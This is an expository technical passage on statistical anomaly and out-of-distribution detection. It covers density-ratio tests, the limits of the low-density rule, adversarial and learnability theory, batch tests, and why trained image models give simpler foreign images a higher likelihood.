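- If anomalies follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 centred on 0, the ratio is 10 × exp(−49.5x²), which is highest at 0. The best test flags a narrow band from −0.063 to 0.063.

The table shows each test's detection rate for each kind of anomaly, and it includes two other tests with the same false alarm rate.

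| Inputs flagged | Uniform anomalies | Anomalies centred on 1 | Anomalies close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond ±1.96 (low-density rule) | 80% | 17% | 0% |
| Above 1.645 | 42% | 26% | 0% |
| From −0.063 to 0.063 | 0.6% | 3% | 47% |
| From −0.051 to 0.052, above 2.45 and below −2.94 | 74% | 10% | 39% |
| A random 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The low-density rule does much worse than flagging inputs at random when the anomalies are close to 0, and the band test does worse than random on the other two kinds.

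Even the best test misses most anomalies in the second and third columns. A test's detection rate cannot exceed its false alarm rate times the highest value of the ratio. For anomalies close to 0, the ratio never exceeds 10, so no test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect more than 50% of them, however accurate its density model is.

The fourth test, whose ratio is the average of the three ratios, is best for a user who expects all three kinds in equal numbers. It detects 41% of such a mixture, compared with 32% for the low-density rule, but is worse than that rule against the first two kinds. A model of the anomalies can therefore be useful without being specific, as long as it includes roughly the right possibilities.

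### When low density is the best test

The first column shows the simplest case in which the low-density rule is optimal. If q is constant, the ratio is a constant divided by p, so ranking inputs from highest to lowest ratio also ranks them from lowest to highest density.

The two rankings can agree even if anomalies are not uniform, as long as the ratio rises whenever the normal density falls. As the normal density falls, the density of anomalies may fall too, but only by a smaller factor. At a single false alarm rate, it is enough that every flagged input has a ratio at least as high as every accepted one.

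This allows anomalies to be most common where normal inputs are also most common. Suppose the anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same centre as the normal data but a standard deviation of 2. Both densities peak at 0, but the ratio is ½ × exp(3x²/8), which is lowest there. The low-density rule is again the best test, with a detection rate of 33%. If the anomalies have a standard deviation below 1, the ratio is highest at the centre, and the rule flags the inputs least likely to be anomalies. The half-contrast images were an example of this in 3,072 dimensions.

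Whether anomalies are uniform depends on the coordinates. If engine faults in the fleet of cars are spread evenly from 5 to 15 kilometres per litre, the best test is the low-density rule in that unit, which flags the most economical cars. It finds 8.0% of the faulty cars, while the same rule in litres per 100 kilometres finds 2.8%. If faults are spread evenly over litres per 100 kilometres, the two percentages are reversed. Choosing a unit for the low-density rule therefore means assuming that faults are uniform in that unit.

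### Coordinates cancel in the ratio

A change of coordinates f divides both densities at x by the same stretch factor:

[q(x) / |det J(x)|] / [p(x) / |det J(x)|] = q(x) / p(x)

If faulty cars are spread uniformly in kilometres per litre, a car that travels 5 kilometres per litre has a density of 0.182 among normal cars and 0.1 among faulty ones, so the faulty-to-normal ratio is 0.55. In litres per 100 kilometres, the stretch factor of 4 reduces these densities to 0.046 and 0.025, and the ratio is still 0.55. The best test therefore flags the same cars in either unit.

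In coordinates where all normal inputs are equally dense, the low-density rule is useless, but the best test is simple. Because p is 1 everywhere, the ratio is just the density of the anomalies, which is the information the low-density rule lacked. For example, if anomalies follow a Gaussian centred on 1, the top 5% of the normal percentiles contain 26% of them.

The probability that a particular input is an anomaly does not depend on the coordinates either. appliedAI TransferLab derives this from Huber's contamination model, in which a share ε of all inputs are anomalies and the rest are normal. Bayes' rule gives

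P(anomaly | x) = ε q(x) / (ε q(x) + (1 − ε) p(x))

Every term contains one density, so the stretch factor cancels again. This posterior probability rises with the density ratio, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the Neyman–Pearson test. The share ε changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

With one anomaly per thousand inputs, a reading of 4 has a 27% probability of being anomalous if anomalies are uniform between −10 and 10, and a 3% probability if they follow the Gaussian centred on 1. If they all lie close to 0, the probability is effectively zero. The density of normal inputs at 4 is 0.00013 in all three cases.

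A rule that El-Yaniv and Nisenson trace to Minter (1975) flags an input when it is more likely to be an anomaly than not, which minimizes the total number of errors. In the same three cases, it would flag readings beyond ±4.24 in the first, readings above 7.41 in the second, and nothing in the third, where anomalies are so rare that even a reading of exactly 0 is 99% likely to be normal. Users who consider a missed anomaly much worse than a false alarm would choose a lower threshold, and those with a fixed limit on false alarms do not need ε to set one.

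Minter's rule can be rewritten so that q disappears. If m(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) + ε q(x) is the density of all inputs together, then

P(anomaly | x) = 1 − (1 − ε) p(x) / m(x)

Minter assumed that users could know or estimate both ε and m from historical data. A user with good records may therefore be able to calculate the posterior without having identified any anomalies, but the records must contain some.

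### Anomalies that are apart, few and spread out

Many users have no anomalies in their records, or too few to estimate their distribution. They can still justify the low-density rule under appliedAI TransferLab's three conditions: anomalies overlap little with the normal data, are rare, and are spread out.

The limited overlap makes good detection possible, but it does not ensure that anomalies have low density. Suppose a jammed instrument gives readings around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.001. A range that contains 99.7% of these readings contains only 0.24% of the normal data, so the two hardly overlap. Flagging every reading in that range would catch practically all the jammed readings, but the low-density rule misses them all.

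The assumption that anomalies are spread out closes this gap. The average density of normal data in a region is the region's probability divided by its volume. If normal inputs rarely fall in a region, their average density there must be low when the region is large, but can still be high when it is tiny. Unlike overlap, which is measured as shared probability, this assumption depends on the coordinates, because volume does.

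The rarity of anomalies doesn't affect the ranking if the density model of the normal data is perfect. It matters when users train the model on unlabelled records, because the model then learns the density of all inputs, including any anomalies. Suppose the anomalies are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they make up one in a thousand inputs, they raise the learned density at 0 by 0.9%. If they make up one in ten, they raise it by 90%, which makes them look even more normal. It is therefore reasonable to treat unlabelled records as normal data when anomalies are rare.

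### Learning the ratio from two samples

If the records contain anomalies, a classifier can learn to rank inputs by the density ratio without being told which records are anomalous. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a classifier to do this by having it distinguish between a clean sample drawn from p and a contaminated sample drawn from the mixture m.

If the samples are the same size, the correct probability that an input x came from the contaminated one is

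h(x) = m(x) / (m(x) + p(x))

A sufficiently flexible classifier approaches this value when trained with a standard loss function on enough data. Dividing the probability by its complement gives

h(x) / (1 − h(x)) = m(x) / p(x) = (1 − ε) + ε × q(x)/p(x)

For any ε above zero, this score rises with the density ratio, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the best test. The classifier needs neither ε nor a label for any individual anomaly. Kasieczka and colleagues note that such methods can be optimal for any signal if they have unlimited data, a flawless reference sample and an arbitrarily powerful model, but that these conditions are never met in practice.

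The most demanding condition is often the number of anomalies. With the Gaussian anomalies centred on 1, a user might already suspect that they lie above 1.645 and only want to confirm it. In a sample with 10% anomalies, 7.1% of readings exceed 1.645, compared with 5% of normal readings. With about 430 readings, this excess is twice the standard deviation expected from chance. With 0.1% anomalies, the share is only 5.02%, and the user would need about 4.3 million readings. Making anomalies a hundred times rarer increases the data needed ten-thousandfold, and a classifier that must also learn where the anomalies lie needs still more.

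The clean sample does not have to be perfectly clean. If it contains a smaller share δ of the same anomalies, the score becomes

[(1 − ε) + ε × q(x)/p(x)] / [(1 − δ) + δ × q(x)/p(x)]

This still rises with the density ratio as long as ε is greater than δ. If the two shares are equal, the samples have the same distribution, so comparing them can't help identify anomalies.

It is more important that the normal inputs have the same distribution in both samples. If a sensor ages between the first sample and the second, the classifier will learn to recognize the ageing and may rank healthy readings as the most anomalous. Physicists get clean samples from simulations or from measurements in neighbouring ranges where the hypothetical particle should not appear, and either source can differ slightly from the true background.

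The low-density rule avoids these difficulties because it does not use the anomalies. Kasieczka and colleagues point out that its performance therefore barely depends on how common the signal is, so it can be the better choice when the signal is very rare. But if the signal lies among the most typical background events, the rule may miss it however much signal there is, whereas a classifier improves as the signal becomes more common. The classifier's ranking, however, is optimal only for anomalies like those in the contaminated sample. If a bank learns the ratio from last year's fraud, for example, the ranking is not guaranteed to be optimal for a new kind of fraud.

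### Inventing the anomalies

Users who have no anomalies can generate artificial ones and train a classifier to distinguish them from normal data. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe several such methods. If the artificial anomalies are uniform, the classifier learns a constant divided by p, which is equivalent to the low-density rule. Le Lan and Dinh likewise note that Bishop's rule can be read as a density ratio with a uniform background.

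Le Lan and Dinh prefer methods that use an explicit background model, such as the compressors and broader image models in some image detectors, because these make the assumption about anomalies visible. They acknowledge that the user still has to guess how anomalies are distributed. The ratio is invariant only if the user converts the background model along with the data. For example, assuming a uniform background in litres per 100 kilometres is a different guess about the faults from assuming one in kilometres per litre.

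A wrong guess about the anomalies can produce a worse test than the low-density rule. If a user chooses a test for anomalies centred on 1 but they are actually centred on −1, the test, which flags readings above 1.645, detects only 0.4% of them. The low-density rule would detect 17%, and flagging inputs at random would detect 5%.

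## What can be promised when the anomalies are unknown

A user who has no examples of anomalies and makes no assumptions about them can still control the false alarm rate, whatever score the detector uses. But no detector can guarantee a higher detection rate than flagging inputs at random unless there is some restriction on which anomalies can occur. Most of the theory is therefore about which restrictions are enough.

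### A false alarm rate that holds for any score

To fix the false alarm rate, the user scores n normal inputs that were held out from training and compares each new input with them. If higher scores mean more anomalous, the new input's conformal p-value is

p-value = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if the p-value is at most α, the intended false alarm rate. Suppose n is 99, α is 5%, and the new input is normal. All 100 scores then come from the same source, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank among them. Its p-value is 5% or less only if it ranks in the top five, which happens 5% of the time. Ties can only make alarms rarer. This test is equivalent to the percentile threshold commonly used with Bishop's rule, which here is the fifth-highest held-out score.

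This argument holds for any score, whether it comes from an exact density, a badly trained model, or even a random number generator, which would flag 5% of normal inputs and 5% of anomalies. A correct false alarm rate is therefore no evidence that a detector can tell anomalies from normal inputs.

With n held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% rate requires at least 19 held-out inputs and a 0.1% rate at least 999. The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible held-out samples, and a particular sample may give a threshold that is too high or too low. El-Yaniv and Nisenson, who set their threshold in much the same way, give the variance of the resulting rate. For a target rate α, it is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when (n + 1)α is a whole number. With 999 held-out inputs and a target of 5%, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so the actual rate usually lies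 between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The false alarm rate is also an average over different kinds of normal input. In the cold store, a low-density rule with a 5% false alarm rate would raise all its false alarms while the doors are open, flagging about one in six of the normal readings taken then.

Most importantly, the normal data must stay the same. If normal readings follow a standard Gaussian when the user sets the threshold and their standard deviation later grows by 20%, a false alarm rate of 5% rises to 10%.

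### Anomalies that a given score cannot detect

Zhang and colleagues proved that every test of single inputs is powerless against some anomalies. The theorem covers any score φ(x), including one that uses the exact density of the normal data. It assumes only that the score does not always identify the input. More precisely, with positive probability under the normal distribution P, the distribution of x given φ(x) must not be concentrated on a single input. Then there are distributions Q, different from P, for which the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, whichever score values the user flags.

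The proof constructs such a distribution:

1. For each score s in that set, choose a group of inputs A(s) that makes up a share a of the normal inputs with score s, where a is above 0 and below 1.
2. To produce an anomaly, draw a normal input, keep its score s and discard the input itself.
3. Draw a replacement from the normal inputs with score s, but first multiply the density inside A(s) by a number λ between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the total probability is 1 again. For all other scores, draw the replacement without any change.

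The share of replacements in A(s) is λa/(λa + 1 − a), which is less than a, so Q differs from P. But each replacement has the same score as the normal input it replaced. Anomalies therefore have the same score distribution as normal inputs, so the AUROC is 0.5 and any rule based on the score flags both equally often.

If normal readings follow a standard Gaussian and a faulty instrument drops their minus signs, the low-density rule flags 5% of the faulty readings, the same share as of normal ones, because x and −x have the same density. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with two coordinates, in which the second changes sign whenever it disagrees with the first. The two signs then always agree, but each coordinate on its own still follows a standard Gaussian, and every point keeps its density under the original distribution.

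The theorem leaves open the possibility that every anomaly can be detected by some score. A detector that flags readings above 1.645 would flag 10% of the readings without minus signs, twice its false alarm rate. But it would flag nothing from an instrument that made every reading negative. Combining several scores does not avoid the problem, because the combination is itself a score. When inputs have two or more coordinates, any continuous score gives some different inputs the same value.

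A simpler construction makes a detector do worse than chance. Any detector that always gives the same answer for the same input will miss every anomaly if they all fall in a small ball inside the region it accepts. This can happen even when the anomalies are easy to distinguish from normal data. Among the Gaussian noise images, a ball of radius 1 around an image of the usual length lies entirely inside the shell that the typicality test accepts, so the test catches no anomalies there. The chance that a normal image falls in the ball is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, so a detector built for these anomalies would catch them all with practically no false alarms.

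### A game against an adversary

In security applications, someone may deliberately look for such a ball. El-Yaniv and Nisenson analysed this as a game, first in 2006 and more fully in 2010. The detector's designer, who knows the distribution P of normal data exactly, chooses the flagging probabilities r(x) and must keep the false alarm rate at or below α. An adversary who knows both P and r then chooses the anomaly distribution Q from a permitted set. The adversary tries to minimise the detection rate, so the designer chooses r to maximise the worst-case detection rate.

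If the adversary may choose any distribution, the designer can guarantee very little, because the adversary can use whichever input the rule is least likely to flag. A deterministic rule, which either always flags a given input or never does, must accept at least one input that occurs in normal data, or its false alarm rate would be 100%. The adversary can use that input every time, which makes the detection rate zero.

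A randomized rule does slightly better. The probability r of flagging an input averages at most α over normal data, so its lowest value cannot be higher than α. The designer's best option is to flag every input that can occur in normal data with the same probability, α. The detector then misses a share of 1 − α of the anomalies among these inputs, or 95% at a 5% false alarm rate. An exact density model helps only by identifying inputs that never occur in normal data, which the detector can always flag.

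### When low density is the best deterministic rule

Most real adversaries have fewer options, and the best rule depends on what they cannot do. El-Yaniv and Nisenson show that the low-density rule is the best deterministic rule in the worst case if the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of permitted attacks has two properties.

Under Property A, the adversary is at least as free to use inputs that are rare among normal data as common ones. If a permitted attack gives one input more probability than a rarer one, there must be another permitted attack, identical on all other inputs, that favours the rarer input by at least as much. Property C concerns inputs that are equally common among normal data. Swapping the probabilities of two such inputs in any permitted attack must give another permitted attack, so the designer gains nothing by treating them differently.

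The best rule in this sense may still be of little use. The set of all distributions has both properties, so the low-density rule is optimal against an unrestricted adversary, but every deterministic rule, including this one, has a detection rate of zero against that adversary.

The properties can also fail in realistic cases. An intruder who has watched legitimate users may imitate their most common behaviour and avoid anything rare, which violates Property A. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with three possible inputs and a false alarm limit of 10%:

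| Input | Probability among normal data | Probability among anomalies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.14 |

A deterministic rule can flag input 1 or input 2 but not both, because together they make up 15% of normal data. The low-density rule flags input 1 and detects 1% of the anomalies. Flagging input 2 instead detects 2%, so the low-density rule is not optimal even among deterministic rules.

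Both do much worse than flagging 10% of all inputs at random. Input 3 has the highest density ratio, but a deterministic rule cannot flag it without exceeding the limit. A randomized rule can flag it with probability 0.10/0.85, or 11.8%, which reaches the limit and detects 11.4% of the anomalies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule within the limit detects more anomalies from this distribution.

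El-Yaniv and Nisenson extend the result to continuous data. The corresponding condition is that when two regions contain equal shares of the normal data, the adversary must be at least as free to use the larger region as the smaller. Like the low-density rule, this condition depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Why randomizing can help

El-Yaniv and Nisenson also study an adversary who must keep a minimum distance from the normal data. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

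D(Q‖P) = the average of log₂(q(x)/p(x)) when x comes from Q

which must be at least Λ bits. An attack that uses a single input of probability p has a divergence of log₂(1/p), so using only very common inputs does not satisfy the requirement. They compare this to an adversary who cannot eavesdrop on legitimate users. Properties A and C both hold here, so the low-density rule is the best deterministic rule. A randomized rule can still be far better.

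Suppose one command accounts for 90% of what legitimate users type, and ten others account for 1% each. The false alarm limit is 5%, and an anomaly must have a divergence of at least 6 bits. A deterministic rule can flag at most five of the rare commands. An adversary who always types the same one of the other five has a divergence of log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and is never caught.

A randomized rule can instead flag each of the ten rare commands half the time, at the same false alarm rate. The adversary now does best by mixing in the common command, which the detector never flags, but the divergence requirement forces at least 94.7% of the attack to be rare commands. The detector therefore flags at least 47% of the attack.

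El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare the designer to an investor who must buy before knowing which assets will rise. Spreading the allowed false alarms over all the rare commands protects against the worst case. El-Yaniv and Nisenson show how to compute the best randomized rule by linear programming, and they compared it with a deterministic rule on randomly generated distributions over 50 inputs, with a 5% false alarm limit. Both rules were ineffective when the required divergence was small. At larger divergences the randomized rule missed significantly fewer anomalies, until the divergence was large enough for the deterministic rule to do equally well.

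A practical drawback of randomizing is that an intruder who needs to succeed only once can keep trying the same command, although each failure raises an alarm that someone may investigate.

Requiring anomalies to diverge from the normal data by some minimum amount also gives no guarantee of detection if the data are continuous. Any accepted region contains balls of arbitrarily small probability, so anomalies confined to such a ball can diverge arbitrarily far from the normal data and still be accepted. To promise a useful detection rate, the designer has to assume limits on where anomalies fall or how concentrated they are.

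### Learning from a finite sample

The game assumes that the designer knows P, but a real detector has to learn from samples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when this is possible in principle. They consider a set of problems, each consisting of a distribution of normal inputs, a distribution of anomalies and the share of inputs that are anomalies. An algorithm receives only normal samples and picks a detector from a fixed class, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. Detection is learnable if, for every problem in the set, the algorithm's average error approaches that of the best detector in the class as the sample grows, and does so at the same rate for all problems.

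If no detection problem is ruled out in advance, detection is not learnable for any class of detectors that offers a real choice. The main obstacle is overlap between normal data and anomalies. When a reading could come from either, the choice that makes the fewest errors depends on how common anomalies are, as in Minter's rule, and normal samples contain no information about their frequency.

This impossibility concerns only reaching the lowest possible error, and a detector that falls short may still be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the user knows the share of anomalies.

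An exact density model detects every anomaly that lies outside the support of the normal data, but learning to detect them from samples can still fail. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of detectors with a finite VC dimension, under mild conditions. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the detectors in a class can divide into normal and anomalous in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible, but it does not here because the algorithm receives no examples of anomalies.

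A theorem about detectors based on fully connected neural networks states that, when anomalies do not overlap with normal data, some network shape makes detecting them learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

A more informative positive result limits how concentrated the data can be. It assumes that an equal mixture of normal data and anomalies has a density between 1/b and b, relative to some fixed and finite measure of volume. If some detector in the class also makes no errors, and the class is not too complex, then detection is learnable and the excess error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. The upper limit b rules out anomalies packed into a tiny ball. This limit makes precise the assumption that anomalies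 are spread out and, like that assumption, depends on how one measures volume.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

### Gaps, smooth densities and convex regions

Garov and Chaudhuri obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition. In *uniform* learning, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is the same for every problem in the set, so the user knows it in advance. In *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm always finishes, but the number of samples it needs may depend on the problem.

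They also propose a general procedure that takes a sample of normal data, considers every problem that could have produced it, and accepts only inputs that could not be anomalies in any of those problems. This detector never misses an anomaly, but it can raise false alarms, which may or may not become rare as the sample grows. For cases where normal data and anomalies do not overlap, the table shows when detection is learnable by this procedure or a variation of it.

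| Further assumption | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap of more than a known distance τ between normal data and anomalies | yes | if the region of normal data has a known maximum width |
| A smooth density for the normal data or for the anomalies | yes | if the region of normal data has a known maximum width |
| A convex region of normal data, in two or more dimensions | no | no |
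| A convex region, and normal data that have a density | yes | no |

For the first row, Garov and Chaudhuri use a class of detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except a single point. All the anomalies are at that point, and no finite sample of normal data reveals where it is. The class has a VC dimension of only 1, so it is learnable in the ordinary sense. The example therefore disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that ordinary learnability would be enough when some detector in the class is perfect. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if a share ε of inputs are anomalies and the only assumption is that normal data and anomalies don't overlap, no algorithm can have an expected error below ε(1 − ε) on every problem. With 10% anomalies, this bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%.

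A known gap τ between normal data and anomalies solves the problem, because no anomaly can lie within τ of a normal sample. The detector accepts everything in a ball of radius τ around each sample and flags the rest. As samples accumulate, these balls cover more of the normal data, but in the worst case the number needed is enormous. If normal images filled a ball of radius 2τ in 3,072 dimensions, covering it would take at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, balls of radius τ. Real images probably occupy a much thinner region, so far fewer may be enough, but the theorem does not give a number.

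The result for smooth densities gives the best support for density-based detection. If the density of normal data cannot change abruptly, it must fall gradually to zero before reaching the anomalies, so few normal inputs lie close to them. An algorithm can therefore estimate the density from samples and accept only regions where the estimate is high enough. This low-density rule provably works under these assumptions, but the user must know a limit on how fast the density can change and be confident that the anomalies do not overlap with the normal data. The guarantee still does not cover the jammed instrument, whose readings lie in the middle of the normal range.

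### Testing many inputs at once

Some anomalies that can't be detected from a single input are obvious in a batch. If an instrument drops its minus signs, ten readings in a row will all be positive, which happens with normal readings only once in 1,024 batches. But the test must measure a property that the anomaly changes. Dropping the minus signs doesn't change the distribution of log-likelihoods here, so the average log-likelihood can't reveal the fault, however large the batch is.

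Other tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, have no such permanent gap. It compares the share of readings below each value with the expected share. With enough readings, it detects any fixed difference between two continuous distributions of a single variable. But batches are limited in size, and at any given size some differences are so small that only a test designed for them can detect them.

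*Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proves a limit on tests that check whether a sample fits a known distribution without assuming a particular alternative. Each small departure from the known distribution has a direction, such as a shift of the average or an increase in spread, and there are infinitely many directions. Any test has a nearly constant detection rate over all departures of a given size, except those in a finite number of directions. Choosing a test therefore means choosing in advance a limited set of departures that it can detect well.

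A calculation shows why a test cannot simply cover more directions. Suppose a user computes k independent statistics from a batch, scales each so that it follows a standard Gaussian for normal data, and raises an alarm if the sum of their squares is too large. The anomalies shift just one of the statistics, by three standard deviations. With a 5% false alarm rate, the detection rates are approximately:

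| Statistics checked | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (the right one) | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |

Each added statistic brings random variation that makes the shift harder to detect. Janssen, in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, finds the same pattern for the best achievable tests. When these tests must cover many dimensions of alternatives, their detection rates become flat compared with those of Neyman–Pearson tests aimed at a single alternative.

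Even a standard test can have no power to detect some kinds of departure from the expected distribution. Pearson's chi-squared test sorts observations into cells and compares the number in each cell with the number expected. *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024) describes departures that this test cannot detect when they are small, because their effects cancel out over the whole range. In simulations of three examples, with the significance level set at 5%, the test rejected the normal distribution about 5% of the time, as often as it would if the data were normal.

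### A batch detector from 2026

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan, 2026) describes a batch detector that uses many statistics from inside a probabilistic circuit, a density model that builds a complex distribution from simple ones. Some nodes of the circuit mix distributions, and others multiply distributions over separate variables. Each node therefore represents a distribution over some of the variables, and the last node represents the distribution of the whole input.

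Most detectors use only the likelihood at the last node. Bhumika and colleagues record the likelihoods at many nodes and average each over the batch. Their score is the distance between these averages and those expected under the model. The circuit's structure lets them calculate the expected averages exactly, along with their normal variation, so they can set a threshold without held-out data.

They tested the method on five tabular datasets, treating one class as normal and each of the other classes in turn as anomalous. They compared it with several other methods, including the typicality test and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general method for comparing two samples. The target false alarm rate was 5%, and the table gives average results on real data.

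| Inputs per batch | Detection, circuit | Detection, MMD | Detection, typicality | False alarms, circuit | False alarms, MMD | False alarms, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 12% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 72% | 68% | 35% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 61% | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 18% | 81% | 75% |

The circuit method is useless on single inputs, but at 10 or 100 inputs it detects far more than the typicality test. At 1,000 inputs, all three methods have false alarm rates well above the target. Each method compares the batch with the trained model, which differs slightly from the real normal data. Random variation shrinks as the batch grows, but the model's error does not, so the tests eventually detect that error. When Bhumika and colleagues drew the normal batches from the model instead, the circuit method's false alarm rate stayed between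 6% and 7% at every batch size.

The problem is worse when the data are harder to model. For images of handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, the circuit method's false alarm rate in batches of 1,000 inputs was also 18%, but at the full 28 by 28 pixels it was 82%. Setting the threshold with held-out batches of real data would restore the guarantee, but a 5% false alarm rate requires at least 19 batches, or 19,000 normal inputs.

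The method also cannot distinguish two distributions that give the same average likelihood at every selected node, however large the batch. Selecting more nodes leaves fewer distributions indistinguishable but does not necessarily improve detection. In a separate comparison with batches of 50, adding the nodes that multiply distributions raised the number of likelihoods from 118 to 261 and lowered the detection rate from 84% to 62%. Bhumika and colleagues do not identify the cause, but one would expect such a loss if the added likelihoods contributed more random variation than information about the anomalies.

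## Why trained image models give some foreign images higher likelihood

The failures described so far mostly involved exact densities and anomalies constructed to fall where density is high. In 2018, researchers found a similar failure in trained models, using standard photo datasets. This finding started a long search for causes and remedies, and is the main reason Le Lan and Dinh's question about perfect models attracted so much interest.

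### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's advice on modern networks in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and calculated the likelihood of house numbers from SVHN. They then repeated the test, training on FashionMNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing and testing on MNIST's handwritten digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

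| Training data | Held-out images of the same kind | Foreign images | Image of a single colour | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) | 0.59 | 15.77 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) | 0.34 | 8.69 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to house numbers (SVHN) than to animals and vehicles. The gap of 1.07 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁴ in density. The whole distribution of SVHN's log-likelihoods had shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few unusual images. The low-density rule did work on random pixels, to which both models assigned extremely low likelihoods.

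Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in other pairs of datasets. A model trained on celebrity faces gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the faces. A model trained on ImageNet gave SVHN a higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and did the same by a smaller margin for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder behaved like Glow on the two pairs in the table.

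Swapping the training and foreign datasets removes the reversal. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on digits gives clothing a lower likelihood than digits. The low-density rule can therefore appear to work very well or not at all on the same two datasets, depending on which one supplies the normal data.

Several simple explanations for SVHN's higher likelihood turned out to be wrong. Of the two terms in a flow's log-likelihood, only the logarithm of the stretch factor came out too high for SVHN. But when Nalisnick and colleagues retrained Glow with the same stretch factor for every image, SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Stopping training early would not have helped, since the gap was there throughout, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models did not help either.

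Dauncey and colleagues later replicated the result with Glow and extended it to a diffusion model. They trained a separate model of each type on each of four image datasets, then tested every model on all four. The training data had surprisingly little effect on the order in which the models ranked the datasets. For the diffusion model, they used only one term of the likelihood bound, the one for the last and least noisy step, because the full bound requires 1,000 runs of the network, or about a minute per image.

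### Simple images

In all these reversals, the foreign images look simpler than the training images. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) examined this pattern in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* by applying models trained on CIFAR-10 to twelve datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters, digits, clothing and house numbers. CIFAR-10 itself came next, above faces, traffic signs and random noise.

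A further experiment varied complexity directly. It started with images of random noise and averaged the pixels in blocks of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and so on, up to a single block of 32 by 32. The likelihood rose at every step. But averaging random pixels also brings their values closer to medium grey, so the experiment changes two things at once.

Nalisnick and colleagues had already proposed low contrast as the explanation. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as the half-contrast static sat inside the Gaussian. For Glow with a constant stretch factor, they approximated the log-likelihood near the average image by a quadratic function, which gives

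average log-likelihood of SVHN − average log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ × (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in red, green and blue, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the network's weights. Since squares cannot be negative, the approximation predicts the reversal for practically any weights. They call the approximation crude, but it also predicts that moving the pixels of any image towards medium grey should raise its likelihood, and this happened for both datasets.

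To measure complexity more generally, Serrà and colleagues losslessly compressed each image and divided the file size by the number of coordinates. The correlation between this measure and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images were the anomalies, its negative log-likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.083 as an anomaly score, close to the 0.077 from compressed size alone.

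Counting helps to explain why simple images can be so dense. There are only 2ⁿ different files of n bits, so few images compress well, and even a small probability is large when so few images share it. Dauncey and colleagues made a similar calculation with volumes for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. They followed a path that snakes through the image row by row and added up the changes in brightness from each pixel to the next. The total never exceeded 102.9 for any digit in the dataset. The set of all points with a total of at most 102.9 has a volume of

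(2 × 102.9)⁷⁸⁴ / 784! ≈ 10⁻¹¹⁷

while the cube of all possible images has a volume of 1. If a model gave this set a probability of one in a million and spread it evenly, every digit would have a density of about 10¹¹¹.

This is still far too low to explain the density Glow gave the digits. Glow scored them at 1.83 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for a uniform distribution over 256 brightness levels, which corresponds to a density of about 10¹⁴⁵⁵. Smoothness along the path therefore explains only a small part of the digits' density on a logarithmic scale. Dauncey and colleagues note that their bound is loose, partly because it ignores how pixels resemble those above and below them.

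### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

An image's complexity predicts whether it will have a high likelihood, but does not explain how a network trained on clothing comes to assign such high likelihood to digits. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) looks for an explanation in the internal workings of the flow.

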